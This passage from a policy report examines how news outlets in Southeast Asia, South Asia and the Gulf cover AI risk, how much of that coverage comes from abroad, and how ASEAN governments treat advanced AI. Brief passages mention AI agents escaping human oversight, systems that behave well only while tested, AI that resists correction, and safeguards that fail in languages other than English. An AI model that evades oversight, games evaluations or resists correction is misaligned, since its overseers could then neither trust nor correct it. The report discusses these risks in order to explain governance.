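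The other studies are consistent with this, although each of them defined the danger differently.

| Study | Percentage of | Loss of control or extinction | Jobs and the economy | Scams, fakes and other misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries, 2022–24 | Articles reporting harm | 7% | 25% | 19% |
| Allaham and colleagues, India, 2022–24 | Articles reporting harm | Part of the 15% on unsafe or faulty systems | 29% | 35% |
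| Sanchis, 45 markets, 2026 | Reasons for distrust in the news | 13% (AI beyond human oversight) | 20% | 37% |

The Indian figure of 15% combines AI that pursues its own goals with ordinary errors and decisions that nobody can explain, so a story about a chatbot inventing a court case would count. CARMA's category of AI beyond human oversight is also broad and would include a bank that lets software refuse loans without review. CARMA tracked 16 recurring narratives in the news, including "AI is out of control" and "AI as an existential threat". Neither was among the top four, which were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race.

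Growth and national competitiveness get much more attention than catastrophe. In Al-Zoubi and colleagues' sample, 9 of the 25 stories from Al Jazeera and CNA used the economic frame and only 2 used the Pandora's box frame. Coverage of AGI is harder to measure because, although both studies by Allaham and colleagues included "general artificial intelligence" as a search term, neither reports how many articles used it.

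Coverage can shift quickly. According to Sanchis, AI beyond human oversight was the leading risk in the news in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in 2026. The academic studies all end by late 2024 and CARMA's ends in June 2026, so none of them covers the weeks in September 2026 when the heads of American companies announced that AGI had arrived.

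CARMA's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, suggests that the amount of news coverage a risk gets is a poor guide to how many people fear it. In the survey, 40% called AI beyond human oversight a serious risk. People could choose several risks, so this figure is not comparable with the 13% in the table.

Counting articles also doesn't show how vividly they describe a danger. *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change between 2020 and 2023, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Readers may remember one such article longer than twenty about productivity. It is unknown whether newspapers in Delhi or Dubai make the same comparisons.

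### Press control and tone

Governments can make coverage of AI more hopeful without censoring it. They can choose the editors of state-owned newspapers, and where publishers need a licence, editors know that the government can withdraw it. If the government has also staked public money and national pride on AI, criticizing AI means criticizing the government. An editor in such a country may publish a warning about foreign scammers but drop one about facial recognition by the police.

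The clearest example of this pattern comes from China. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found pride and optimism throughout and almost no mention of risk. Al-Zoubi and colleagues' results weakly support this pattern. Al Jazeera English, which the Qatari government funds, and CNA, which Singapore's public broadcaster owns, were both less negative about AI than the privately owned CNN.

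India is the main evidence that state ownership does not fully explain positive coverage of AI. The three Indian newspapers in Piper and Pearman's study are privately owned, yet they were as positive about AI as the Gulf outlets. Private ownership does not make a newspaper independent, and India ranks low for press freedom. Newspaper owners there may have other businesses that depend on the government's goodwill. But they may also be hopeful about AI for the same reasons as many of their readers.

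Piper and Pearman offer a different explanation, that North American news is gloomier about everything. They also examined 4,000 articles that were about something else but mentioned AI or matched the search by accident. About 41% of the North American ones were negative, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. However, the published instructions asked the models how each story represented AI. If the researchers used the same wording for these articles, the results are weak evidence about the tone of the news in general.

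Hopeful coverage may also be accurate, since a reporter in Abu Dhabi has new data centres and investments to write about, while one in Detroit may have layoffs. Reliance on company announcements and foreign news agencies could also make coverage more positive. None of these studies compared how state-run and independent outlets in the same country covered the same events, which researchers would need to do to isolate the effect of state control.

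State control of the media does not necessarily make coverage of AI positive. Singapore's media are closely tied to the state, but they wrote more about risk and regulation after ChatGPT appeared. When officials worry about scams or deepfakes, newspapers that follow the government's lead will report those worries prominently. State control may therefore have more effect on which dangers the news covers than on how many.

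### What the studies leave out

Most people in these regions do not get their news from the outlets in these studies. In India and Pakistan, far more people follow the news in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Urdu than in English. Apart from the small Indonesian study, almost all the academic evidence comes from English-language news. Paywalls narrowed this evidence further. Allaham and colleagues could download only 26% of the articles they selected for the 27-country study and 18% for the six-country study.

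Newspaper archives don't cover television, online video or messaging apps, although social media and YouTube were the main sources for the Indonesian AI users in kumparan's survey. An archive would not include, for example, a Hindi news channel's hour-long coverage of a deepfake of a film star, or a warning about cloned voices shared in a family WhatsApp group.

It is hard to guess how these sources would change the results. Alarming claims do well in television debates and viral videos, so these could cover machines taking over much more than the English press does. A provincial newspaper may hardly mention AI until a local person loses money to a scam.

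## How much of the discussion is imported

Newspapers in Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Gulf probably take much of their news about foreign AI companies from foreign news agencies, and the heads of American firms dominate AI news worldwide. The papers' interpretations of the news are more local. Indian and Gulf papers write about AI more hopefully than North American ones, and Southeast Asian outlets have reworked foreign news around national interests. No study seems to have counted how much of these regions' AI news comes from abroad, so the best evidence concerns other subjects or other continents.

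### Four kinds of import

Imported discourse is coverage or argument whose text, sources or framing come from abroad. Researchers can ask who wrote a story, whom it quotes, which events it covers and what it presents as the problem. A story is often imported in some of these respects and local in others. A reporter in Karachi may write an original article on chatbots but quote only Californian executives. An editor in Dhaka may print a foreign agency report unchanged under a headline about Bangladeshi garment workers.

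Text is the easiest imported material to count. Researchers can record how many articles credit a news agency or a foreign newspaper, or use software to find passages that match agency copy. The code behind a web page can also reveal a reprint. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) covers how mathematicians reacted to more than 350 AI-generated findings from OpenAI, and its code gives a New York Times web address as the original.

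The closest thing to a count for AI news comes from Africa. For *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025) collected articles from 26 countries with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline, limiting most of the countries with the largest output to about 100 articles each. They classified 724 of the articles by author and concluded that Western authors dominate the coverage. According to the researchers' own summary on the trade site State of Digital Publishing, African journalists and outlets wrote about 29% of the articles, Western news organisations 21% and Western journalists 5%. The Western total of 26% is slightly below the African share, so "dominate" seems too strong unless some of the remaining authors, such as technology news sites, were also Western.

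To count sources, researchers list everyone an article quotes, with their employer and country. In CARMA's worldwide sample of AI news from 2026, Sanchis finds that chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the leading commentators, regulators 22% and academics 14%. The ten most prominent individuals all run companies based in the United States or Europe, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman account for 58% of the ten's combined share. Nationality can complicate such a count. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, grew up in Hyderabad, so an Indian newspaper can treat him as a local success as well as an American executive. The figures also combine all 45 markets, so they cannot show whether Malaysian readers come across Musk more often than their own ministers.

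*Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (Yousuf, 2026) compared the news agendas of 18 English-language outlets, including three each in Bangladesh, India and Malaysia, with those of four leading American and British outlets. It covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and two UN climate conferences, not AI. Yousuf correlated each outlet's weekly share of stories on a subject with the share in the four leading outlets, after adjusting for the number of events that week. A score of 1 would mean the shares rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.38 for outlets in Bangladesh, Kenya and South Africa, and 0.27 for those in India, Malaysia and Nigeria. These correlations are weak, and the measurements are unreliable. The Malaysian site Malay Mail, for example, scored 0.81 on Ukraine with one news archive and 0.36 with another.

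Frames are the hardest to count, because someone has to judge what each article presents as the problem. Piper and Pearman come closest to counting them for AI. They found that North American articles drew more cautionary lessons than articles elsewhere, which suggests that newspapers in Delhi and Dubai do not simply repeat the American view.

### How foreign material reaches readers

News agencies sell newsrooms subscriptions to ready-made stories, which cost far less than a correspondent in San Francisco. The largest Western agencies are the Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP). Bloomberg specialises in business news, including a lot of AI news. China's state agency, Xinhua, also supplies newsrooms abroad. An editor can print an agency story whole, shorten it or work parts of it into a local reporter's article.

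Yousuf counted how many of each outlet's foreign stories credited an agency.

| Outlet | Country | Credited AP, AFP or Reuters | Credited a national agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay Mail | Malaysia | 94% | 3% |
| The Daily Star | Bangladesh | 82% | 1% |
| bdnews24.com | Bangladesh | 56% | 0% |
| Times of India | India | 55% | 8% |
| The Hindu | India | 35% | 8% |
| New Sarawak Tribune | Malaysia | 28% | 58% |
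| Hindustan Times | India | 20% | 4% |
| Malaysiakini | Malaysia | 8% | 54% |
| New Age | Bangladesh | 0% | 0% |

Across the three outlets in each country combined, Western agencies supplied about 61% of the foreign stories in Malaysia, 51% in Bangladesh and 35% in India. But the outlets within a country differ so much that choosing another three could have changed how the countries ranked. The zero for New Age may mean that it used no agency copy or that it used some without credit. The nine outlets' own staff abroad supplied almost none of their foreign stories.

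These percentages apply only to foreign news. If 60 of a newspaper's 100 AI stories were about events abroad, and it relied on agencies for those as much as the Times of India did, about 33 of the 100 would be agency copy. A newspaper that writes mainly about local start-ups and ministries would use much less.

Licensed brands may make foreign influence look larger than it is. CNN Indonesia licenses its name from the American network, but an Indonesian media group runs it, and its journalists write in Indonesian. Counting the outlet as foreign because of its name would misclassify much local reporting, though counting it as local would miss any material translated from CNN.

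Many people also get foreign material without any local editor. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,008 officials, researchers, businesspeople and other opinion-makers from all eleven ASEAN members. Respondents each chose their three main sources of geopolitical news. Local news sites came first with 87%, followed by social media with 85% and foreign news sites with 68%. The share who chose foreign sites ranged from 51% in Vietnam to 85% in Timor-Leste. The popular foreign sites included Singapore's CNA and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, so not all of this foreign news comes from Western outlets. Respondents were much better educated than the public, so they probably read more foreign news than the public does.

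On social media, people can easily lose track of where an idea came from. An Indonesian creator may translate a clip from an American podcast, add a joke about Jakarta traffic and post it on a Chinese-owned platform. Sanchis reports that podcasts have become an important place for chief executives to argue for AI at length, and short clips can reach many more people than the full interview.

Executives also bring their message in person. Altman visited Abu Dhabi, New Delhi and Jakarta on a world tour in 2023. Such visits give reporters a local event, a local audience and questions about their own country, so the articles look local by most measures, even though their main source is the head of an American company that sells AI products.

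Western-funded training and research institutes influence the discussion more slowly. Yousuf cites research from wartime Afghanistan, where American-funded organisations trained many journalists. Afghan and Pakistani journalists searched the American media for facts and insight, but also resented those media. In AI policy, a foreign foundation may pay for a fellowship, a conference or a local institute's report. Such funding can spread foreign ideas, but it doesn't prove that the recipients borrowed their views. A scholar in Manila who already worries about advanced AI has good reason to apply to a funder who shares that worry.

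### Dependence and domestication

Researchers have long debated how far newsrooms in poorer countries can choose what they say about the world. According to the dependence account, these newsrooms print what rich countries' agencies supply because they cannot afford to gather foreign news themselves. Research that Yousuf reviews found that Pakistani newspapers copy what AP, AFP and Reuters offer and hardly try to appoint correspondents. A rival account holds that editors select foreign news according to national interests. W. A. E. Skurnik argued this in 1981 with evidence from Kenya, and called the dependence explanation an oversimplification.

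Both accounts can be true of the same newspaper. *Framing the Xi–Biden meeting in news coverage* (2025) examined 263 articles about the meeting from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. The outlets relied mainly on news agencies to set their agenda, but their most common theme was advancing national interests, above all in Malaysia. This is an example of domestication, in which outlets rewrite foreign news to address local concerns. Domestication is probably easier with a summit that affects regional trade and security than with the release of a new chatbot.

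Indian newspapers show a similar mixture. Piper and Pearman studied the same three Indian newspapers as Yousuf. These newspapers credited Western agencies for 20% to 55% of their foreign stories, but their articles on AI were much less negative than North American ones. Domestic AI stories may account for much of the difference, because a newspaper can cover an Indian start-up without American copy.

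Yousuf also tested whether outlets follow the leading Western ones because they lack money, admire prestigious newspapers or run whatever others are running. Only one of the nine main statistical tests found the expected effect, which was that outlets relying wholly on agency copy covered an event about four hours sooner than outlets that used none. Reliance on agencies had no clear effect on how much attention a subject got or how the outlets framed it, but the study included so few outlets that it could have missed a real effect on either.

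Even the result on timing can be explained without one newspaper copying another, since agency reports reach Dhaka and London at the same moment and newspapers in both cities can publish them together. Yousuf then had language models play the editors of the 18 outlets, and switched each possible motive on and off to see which best reproduced the real coverage. No motive did clearly better than the others. One problem was that the rule for dependence left 17 of the 18 simulated outlets with only agency reports, unlike the real outlets.

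### Three stories

Three recent stories illustrate how these kinds of import combine. They are examples, and cannot show what most coverage is like.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) appeared under "United States" at 4 a.m. the next day, Singapore time. A tag in the page's code appears to mark the text as coming from outside the newspaper. AsiaOne's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) appeared about four hours after Newsday (2026), a New York newspaper, ran an Associated Press report with the same headline and opening sentence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher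 Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) credits Bloomberg.

Other outlets used Asian writers or agencies. Prokerala's *Mathematicians claim proof of 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis using AI, human methods* (2026) comes from the Indian agency IANS. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* (Kanjilal, 2026) is a column for The New Indian Express, and CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) is a commentary by a professor.

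| Outlet | Origin of the text | People named in the headline or opening | Angle there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Straits Times, Singapore | Apparently outside copy, with a Reuters photograph | Alpöge | A great puzzle, perhaps solved |
| AsiaOne, Singapore | AP | Alpöge | A claim by an AI company's employee |
| Deccan Chronicle, India | Bloomberg | Alpöge | The same, with his reasons for the timing |
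| Prokerala, India | IANS | Alpöge, and two mathematicians linked to Stanford | A contest between AI-assisted and human proofs |
| The New Indian Express, India | Columnist | Alpöge | A South Indian pun, and the effect on cryptography |
| CNA, Singapore | Commentary by a professor | None | How mathematicians can adapt |

The IANS report shows why text and sources need separate counts. An Indian agency filed it from New Delhi, but everyone named in its opening works in the United States. It framed the story as a contest between human and machine, which differed from the AP's angle but wasn't particularly Indian. "AI-yo", a play on an exclamation common in South India, is the only clearly local touch in any of the six headlines.

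Reprints can also be out of date. IANS reported on 21 November that Alpöge's work had passed several important computer checks, but Deccan Chronicle still called it a claim in its headline the next day. The communities that maintain Lean, the language the proof is written in, have since verified it.

None of the six headlines presents the proof as a warning about AI, though some Americans did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of advanced AI development, who compared the result to a private company announcing that it had made a huge quantity of partly enriched uranium. He fears that methods that work on mathematics will also work on improving AI itself. News agencies carried news of the proof to Singapore and India within hours, but Yudkowsky's argument did not reach the headlines. All six outlets publish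 in English and none is in the Gulf, so the contrast with American commentary may not hold for readers in Riyadh or for people who read Hindi, Thai or Indonesian.

#### The statement against superintelligence

The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence gave editors in Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Gulf little local material. Hardin's press release names more than two dozen supporters, including American military and religious figures, British royals and a former Irish president, but none based in those regions. The release refers to a "growing global consensus", but the poll it offers as evidence covers only the United States.

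A newspaper that relied on the release would therefore have imported its text, sources, agenda and framing. An editor in Jakarta who wanted a local angle would have had to search the full list for an Indonesian signatory or call an Indonesian researcher. We don't know how many editors in these regions did so.

#### The Grok scandal

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users made sexualised deepfakes of real people with it. The company and the technology were foreign, but Southeast Asian governments made the decisions to block it, so local reporters could question their own ministers and speak to people nearby whom the images had harmed.

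Sanchis picks out two headlines that frame the scandal differently. One refers to "the European court's criticisms of Grok", which makes it a legal matter. The other, "Southeast Asia needs AI sovereignty - the Grok scandal proved it", treats dependence on a foreign company as the underlying problem, which stricter rules against fake images would only partly solve. The second headline shows that a foreign product can prompt an argument about the region's own interests, though one headline cannot show that most of the region's press took this view.

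### China as a second source

Imported ideas about AI can also come from China. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, 56% of respondents named China as the most influential economic power in Southeast Asia, and 52% would choose it over the United States if the region had to align with one of them. The news sources that respondents named include China's state broadcaster CGTN, but more of them are Western outlets, such as the BBC, Reuters, Bloomberg and the New York Times.

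Chinese companies get little attention in AI news worldwide. Among the 15 most visible companies in Sanchis's sample, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud together had 4% of the coverage, and American-owned companies had the rest. China is much more prominent as a rival to the United States, and competition between the two made up 41% of the geopolitical conflicts mentioned in AI coverage. Eco-Business' *Southeast Asia and AI adoption* describes countries in the region as trying to keep some autonomy from both.

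More Chinese material would probably make coverage more hopeful, given how positive the Chinese press is about AI. Yousuf's measure of reliance on news agencies would not capture this material because it includes only AP, AFP and Reuters. A newspaper that replaced Reuters with Xinhua would therefore seem to have become less dependent on agencies.

### Is AI risk a borrowed concern?

Critics of the debate on AGI and extinction can point out that the idea of existential risk comes from a philosopher at Oxford, the best-known public statements come from American campaign groups, and most of the leading companies are in California. People in these regions seem to have other priorities. Their newspapers rarely mention extinction, and when Singaporeans named AI's harms in their own words, nearly half of the answers were about scams and other cybersecurity threats.

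A ministry with five people working on AI cannot study superintelligence, stop voice-cloning scams and help laid-off call-centre workers all at once. If it takes its priorities from the foreign debate, it may neglect harms that its citizens already suffer. Governments also have reason to ask who would benefit from limits on powerful AI.

Piper and Pearman suggest that some of the alarm could also reflect the general gloominess of North American news rather than anything about the technology. They warn against mistaking the alarm for a global consensus.

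People outside the West raise these dangers too. Abungu and colleagues list loss of control among the reasons for poorer countries to care about advanced AI, Singapore brought together the researchers behind the *Consensus*, and several of the 25 countries have nominees on the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*. These examples show that the concern has local supporters, but they are weaker evidence that it arose locally, because all three are part of an international debate in which Western researchers are prominent.

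Worries about scams have stronger local roots. In Lin and colleagues' survey, 51% of opinion-makers named global scam operations as a top geopolitical concern, a larger share than named aggressive behaviour in the South China Sea. Criminal groups run large scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia, so Southeast Asians did not have to learn about the problem from American newspapers.

AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on, is a more mixed case. Former colonies have their own reasons to dislike dependence, and Allaham and colleagues say that researchers need to account for colonial ties when studying how the press in poorer countries discusses AI. But Europeans also talk about sovereignty. In Sanchis's worldwide sample, about 6% of the discussion of AI sovereignty was about the European Union's sovereignty, compared with 4% about Emirati investments and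 less than 1% about Saudi strategy.

People who care about national sovereignty have their own reason to care about loss of control of AI, even if they first read about it in an American newspaper. A country that runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign AI system cannot correct that system if it behaves dangerously, and may not even learn that something has gone wrong. A critic who accepts that scams and sovereignty are local concerns therefore has less reason to call AGI risk a foreign one.

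Where an idea comes from is also weak evidence of whether it is true. Scientists in Europe and North America did much of the early work on climate change, and rich countries' media have done much to set the agenda. Yet 60% of Southeast Asian opinion-makers now call climate change one of the region's three main challenges, a larger share than for any other issue. In Yousuf's study, outlets in Bangladesh, Kenya and South Africa followed the leading Western outlets most closely on the climate conferences, with an average score of 0.64, and least closely on Gaza, with 0.19. Bangladesh has a great deal to lose from rising seas, so paying close attention to a foreign agenda can also serve a country's own interests.

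The comparison with climate change has limits. People in Bangladesh can see floods and measure sea levels, while loss of control over powerful AI is still mostly a forecast supported by laboratory experiments. Governments in these regions have to rely more on foreign experts, who disagree with one another, and few local researchers have enough access to leading models to check the claims themselves.

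Optimism about AI is imported too. Executives make up more than half of the leading commentators in Sanchis's sample, and coverage featuring chief executives is more positive than coverage featuring any other group. Companies also spend more on launches, tours and advertising than any safety institute can. Some of the optimism is local, and Sanchis's examples of positive headlines include one about an Emirati programme to train AI specialists and one about a Singaporean minister's support for AI courses. But an editor who rejects warnings about AGI because they come from California would, to be consistent, have to be just as suspicious of Californian promises about productivity.

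## What ASEAN and its members say about advanced AI

Southeast Asian governments have acknowledged in writing that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they treat this as a question for the future. Their documents deal mainly with growth, scams, false information and data protection. ASEAN publishes the region's common AI guidance, which is voluntary. Singapore does far more work on advanced AI than its neighbours.

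### ASEAN's two guides

ASEAN (2024) wrote its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* for organisations that use "traditional" AI for commercial, non-military purposes. Traditional AI sorts data or makes predictions, such as whether a bank's customer will repay a loan. The Guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and asks organisations to match human supervision to the level of risk. A person may approve each decision, watch and step in when necessary, or leave the system to run alone. This scheme works only if people can take back control when they want to, which they could not do in a loss-of-control scenario.

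The 2024 Guide also lists six risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images:

- mistakes, and people treating the system as human
- false answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- copyright infringement
- loss of privacy
- bias

All six are present harms. A year later, ASEAN (2025) added more distant dangers in an expanded guide to generative AI. One page, headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration", covers the most advanced systems. It mentions criminals using AI to make biological weapons, and experts' disagreement over whether AI could escape human constraint. It also describes "misalignment", in which self-improving agents work without human oversight and pursue goals that harm people. This is close to what researchers mean by loss of control, although the page does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

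ASEAN qualifies the warning heavily, describing these risks as not widespread in the region and reporting a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not escape human control. That was a fair summary in January 2025, but the August 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* shows that it is now out of date. ASEAN's expanded guide also describes generative AI systems as "not creative, self-aware, or intelligent", which gives officials little reason to prepare for today's AI agents.

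ASEAN recommends that members share their findings on safety and alignment research, agree on regional research priorities and encourage their safety institutes to work together. These steps would help governments understand the dangers of advanced AI, but they would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous system. ASEAN concludes that the new challenges "do not outweigh the substantial opportunities".

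### Consensus and voluntary guidance

Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI, which reports to a committee of senior digital officials. The committee prepares decisions for the digital ministers, and national leaders adopt some texts at summits. Members decide by consensus, so a text goes ahead only if no government objects.

If ten of the eleven members wanted compulsory tests for powerful models, but the eleventh feared that tests would drive away investors in its data centres, the ten could not outvote it. They would have to turn the rule into a recommendation or make their own agreement outside ASEAN. Drafters therefore have good reason to leave out anything a member might reject.

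Governments and companies can adopt all, part or none of any guide ASEAN publishes. The expanded guide does not change anyone's legal duties, and ASEAN has no regulator that could inspect a developer or impose a fine.

Voluntary guidance can still have influence because small administrations copy it. Chua and colleagues describe how Brunei drafted a national guide in about three months, with principles similar to ASEAN's. Copying saves a lot of work but spreads the original's gaps. A country that followed only the 2024 Guide would have a framework for loan software but very little on autonomous agents.

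Binding rules are rare partly because the members differ so much. In a 2024 index of responsible AI that Chua and colleagues cite, Singapore ranked 11th in the world, while Laos and Myanmar were in the bottom 15%. Laos could not enforce rules designed for Singapore's regulators. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* attributes the light touch of the 2024 Guide to these differences, and praises it as "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based". The council represents American companies, which benefit from light rules.

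Members also compete with one another. *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS* (Bernhardt, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), a master's project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, compares policy documents from four countries and draws on interviews with five people about each. Interviewees on Indonesia described its engagement with ASEAN as largely symbolic, and saw more competition for foreign investment than cooperation. The students wrote to about 200 experts to get 20 interviews, so these views may not be typical.

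ASEAN members can reach formal agreements by consensus. In November 2026 they signed a digital economy pact. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said it had taken several years to negotiate and reflected members' differing readiness, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). The pact was attractive because ASEAN hopes the region's digital economy will grow from $300 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. An agreement on AI safety would be harder to win support for, because it would protect against a danger governments consider distant.

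### The AI safety network

ASEAN's main new institution for AI is the ASEAN AI Safety Network. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, the bloc's secretary-general, Kao (2025), linked the plan for the network to "the rising urgency for humanity to shape AI's trajectory". This is some of the strongest language an ASEAN official has used about AI, though it does not specify a danger.

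National leaders founded the ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The opening lines of their declaration mention AI's "significant potential" before its risks (ASEAN, 2025). Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes the network as voluntary. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

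The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) says the network is meant to spread good practice, train officials, support research and work with industry and foreign partners. It could, for example, teach a Cambodian regulator how to test a chatbot in Khmer. It could also warn members about a dangerous model if a developer or a foreign safety institute shared the information. But it could not force an American or Chinese company to open its models for inspection.

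### The Philippine chair

In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, announced that the country would offer ASEAN a regulatory framework for AI based on its own draft laws. By October 2026, the year the Philippines chaired ASEAN, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr was presenting the bloc's digital economy pact as the region's guide on AI, according to CNA's *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy* (2026). A pact meant to integrate markets constrains AI developers less than a regulatory framework would.

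Other ASEAN statements that year were mostly about using AI safely in ordinary settings. The *Digital Outlook*, dated July 2026, concentrates on cybersecurity and digital skills. Its executive summary lists AI-generated threats, data breaches, cyberattacks, misinformation and scams, but not AGI or loss of control. The report's data are from before October 2025, and its contributors include Google employees. In November, ASEAN and India promised to use AI ethically in disaster management, including early warnings, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026).

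Australia set out to promote its AI safety standards at the November summit while also helping the United States take control of AI supply chains from China, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). This makes it harder for ASEAN governments to treat safety standards as neutral. In the opinion column *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) argue that an AI hotline between Washington and Beijing would help the superpowers manage crises but would not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of advanced AI.

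Singapore has done more on AI safety than any other ASEAN member, but its plans as the next ASEAN chair lead with economic benefits. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, set out the plans in June 2026. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that they centre on helping companies adopt AI and move data between countries. Singapore will also try to align the region's approaches to AI governance, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026).

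### Singapore

Singapore is the only country in the region with an established body for testing and researching the safety of advanced AI. In 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute, unlike Britain and the United States, whose institutes are part of government. As of mid-2025 it was the only Southeast Asian member of the international network of such institutes, according to Chua and colleagues.

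Much of Singapore's practical work deals with languages, including tests with Japan of whether AI models' safeguards work outside English. If a model refuses to help with a scam in English but agrees in Malay or Thai, a company that tests only in English will miss the problem. Singapore has also released Project Moonshot, a free set of tools that runs standard tests on a model and generates prompts designed to make it misbehave. These methods can expose dangerous behaviour in advanced systems as well as ordinary chatbots, though a system that behaves well only when tested could pass.

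The *Singapore Consensus* deals more directly with advanced AI. Its first edition, published in 2025, came out of a meeting Singapore hosted for researchers from leading companies and universities, including Americans and Chinese. It divides safety research into assessing a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them after release. Keeping control includes monitoring a system for signs of trouble and making sure people can still shut it down. The document lists research priorities that the scientists agreed on, but does not commit Singapore or any other government to limits.

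In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the United Nations for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). CNA's summary refers to AI risks in general, so it is weak evidence of what Singapore's government thinks about AGI.

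Singapore prefers guidelines to laws for AI. Its 2024 framework for generative AI is voluntary and covers subjects including testing and incident reporting. An exception is a 2024 law that bans digitally manipulated content in online election advertising. Bernhardt and colleagues describe a Singaporean framework for AI agents that limits which tools they can use and how independently they can act. The researchers connect these limits to national control of data, but the limits would also reduce the damage a misbehaving agent could do.

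Commercial interests may explain part of Singapore's lead. One person Bernhardt and colleagues interviewed about the country said its AI governance was mainly about "maintaining attractiveness and trust for major foreign players". Another said that bias, misinformation and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions were becoming more important. Five interviews are too few to establish the government's motives. But if safety work helps Singapore attract companies, the government has less reason to support rules that would drive them away.

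### Other governments

Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore have accepted stronger language on AI risk than ASEAN uses. In November 2023 they signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of problems in controlling them. Britain had prepared the text, so signing it is weak evidence of a government's own priorities. Indonesia then missed the 2024 summit in Seoul, the Philippines missed the 2025 one in Paris, and Malaysia missed all three summits. Chua and colleagues think that limited staff and more urgent problems may explain such absences better than a lack of interest.

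**Malaysia** proposed the safety network and will host its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. In January 2026 its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, called the network a milestone in ASEAN's commitment to "safe, trusted and responsible" AI, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Malaysia also lists the network among its priority economic projects, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. The country is building many data centres, so a reputation for trustworthy AI has commercial value.

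**Indonesia** treats AI mainly as a way to become a high-income country by 2045. Its national roadmap lists safety and robustness among its priorities, but the government missed its September 2025 target for a presidential regulation on AI ethics and safety. The regulation was still under legal review when Bernhardt and colleagues reported in May 2026. One of their interviewees said that for most people, including those in government, "AI is ChatGPT". Officials who think of AI as a chatbot may find it hard to imagine an AI system that resists correction.

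**Vietnam** has gone furthest towards binding law. It is the only member for which ASEAN lists a dedicated AI law with a starting date, 1 March 2026. A 2024 resolution also names AI among the country's new strategic drivers of growth. Chua and colleagues report that Vietnam's difficult geopolitical position has led the government to emphasise cybersecurity and national control of data. An AI law could therefore greatly affect Vietnamese companies without addressing loss of control over AI.

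**The Philippines** is unusually open to binding rules. Romualdez's statement of January 2024 drew on bills in Congress, and Chua and colleagues counted four broad AI bills by mid-2025. One would create an AI bureau to protect workers' rights and prevent job losses. Call centres and other outsourced services employ about 1.3 million Filipinos and produce around 9% of national income, so legislators have reason to worry about automation.

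**Thailand** drafted a royal decree in 2022 that would sort AI uses by risk, as the European Union does. It would ban social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behaviour, and would subject chatbots only to transparency rules. Such a scheme regulates uses of AI, so it could miss a general-purpose system that is dangerous whatever its owner intends. Several agencies share responsibility for AI in Thailand, and experts there worry that policy will change with each government.

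### What officials mean by "safety"

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* is the broadest study of how policymakers in the region think about AI safety. It draws on six roundtables that the non-profit AI Safety Asia held between September 2024 and March 2025, with over 1,000 participants and more than 30 panellists, including current and former officials, academics, businesspeople and campaigners. AI Safety Asia's researchers and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, then added evidence from documents.

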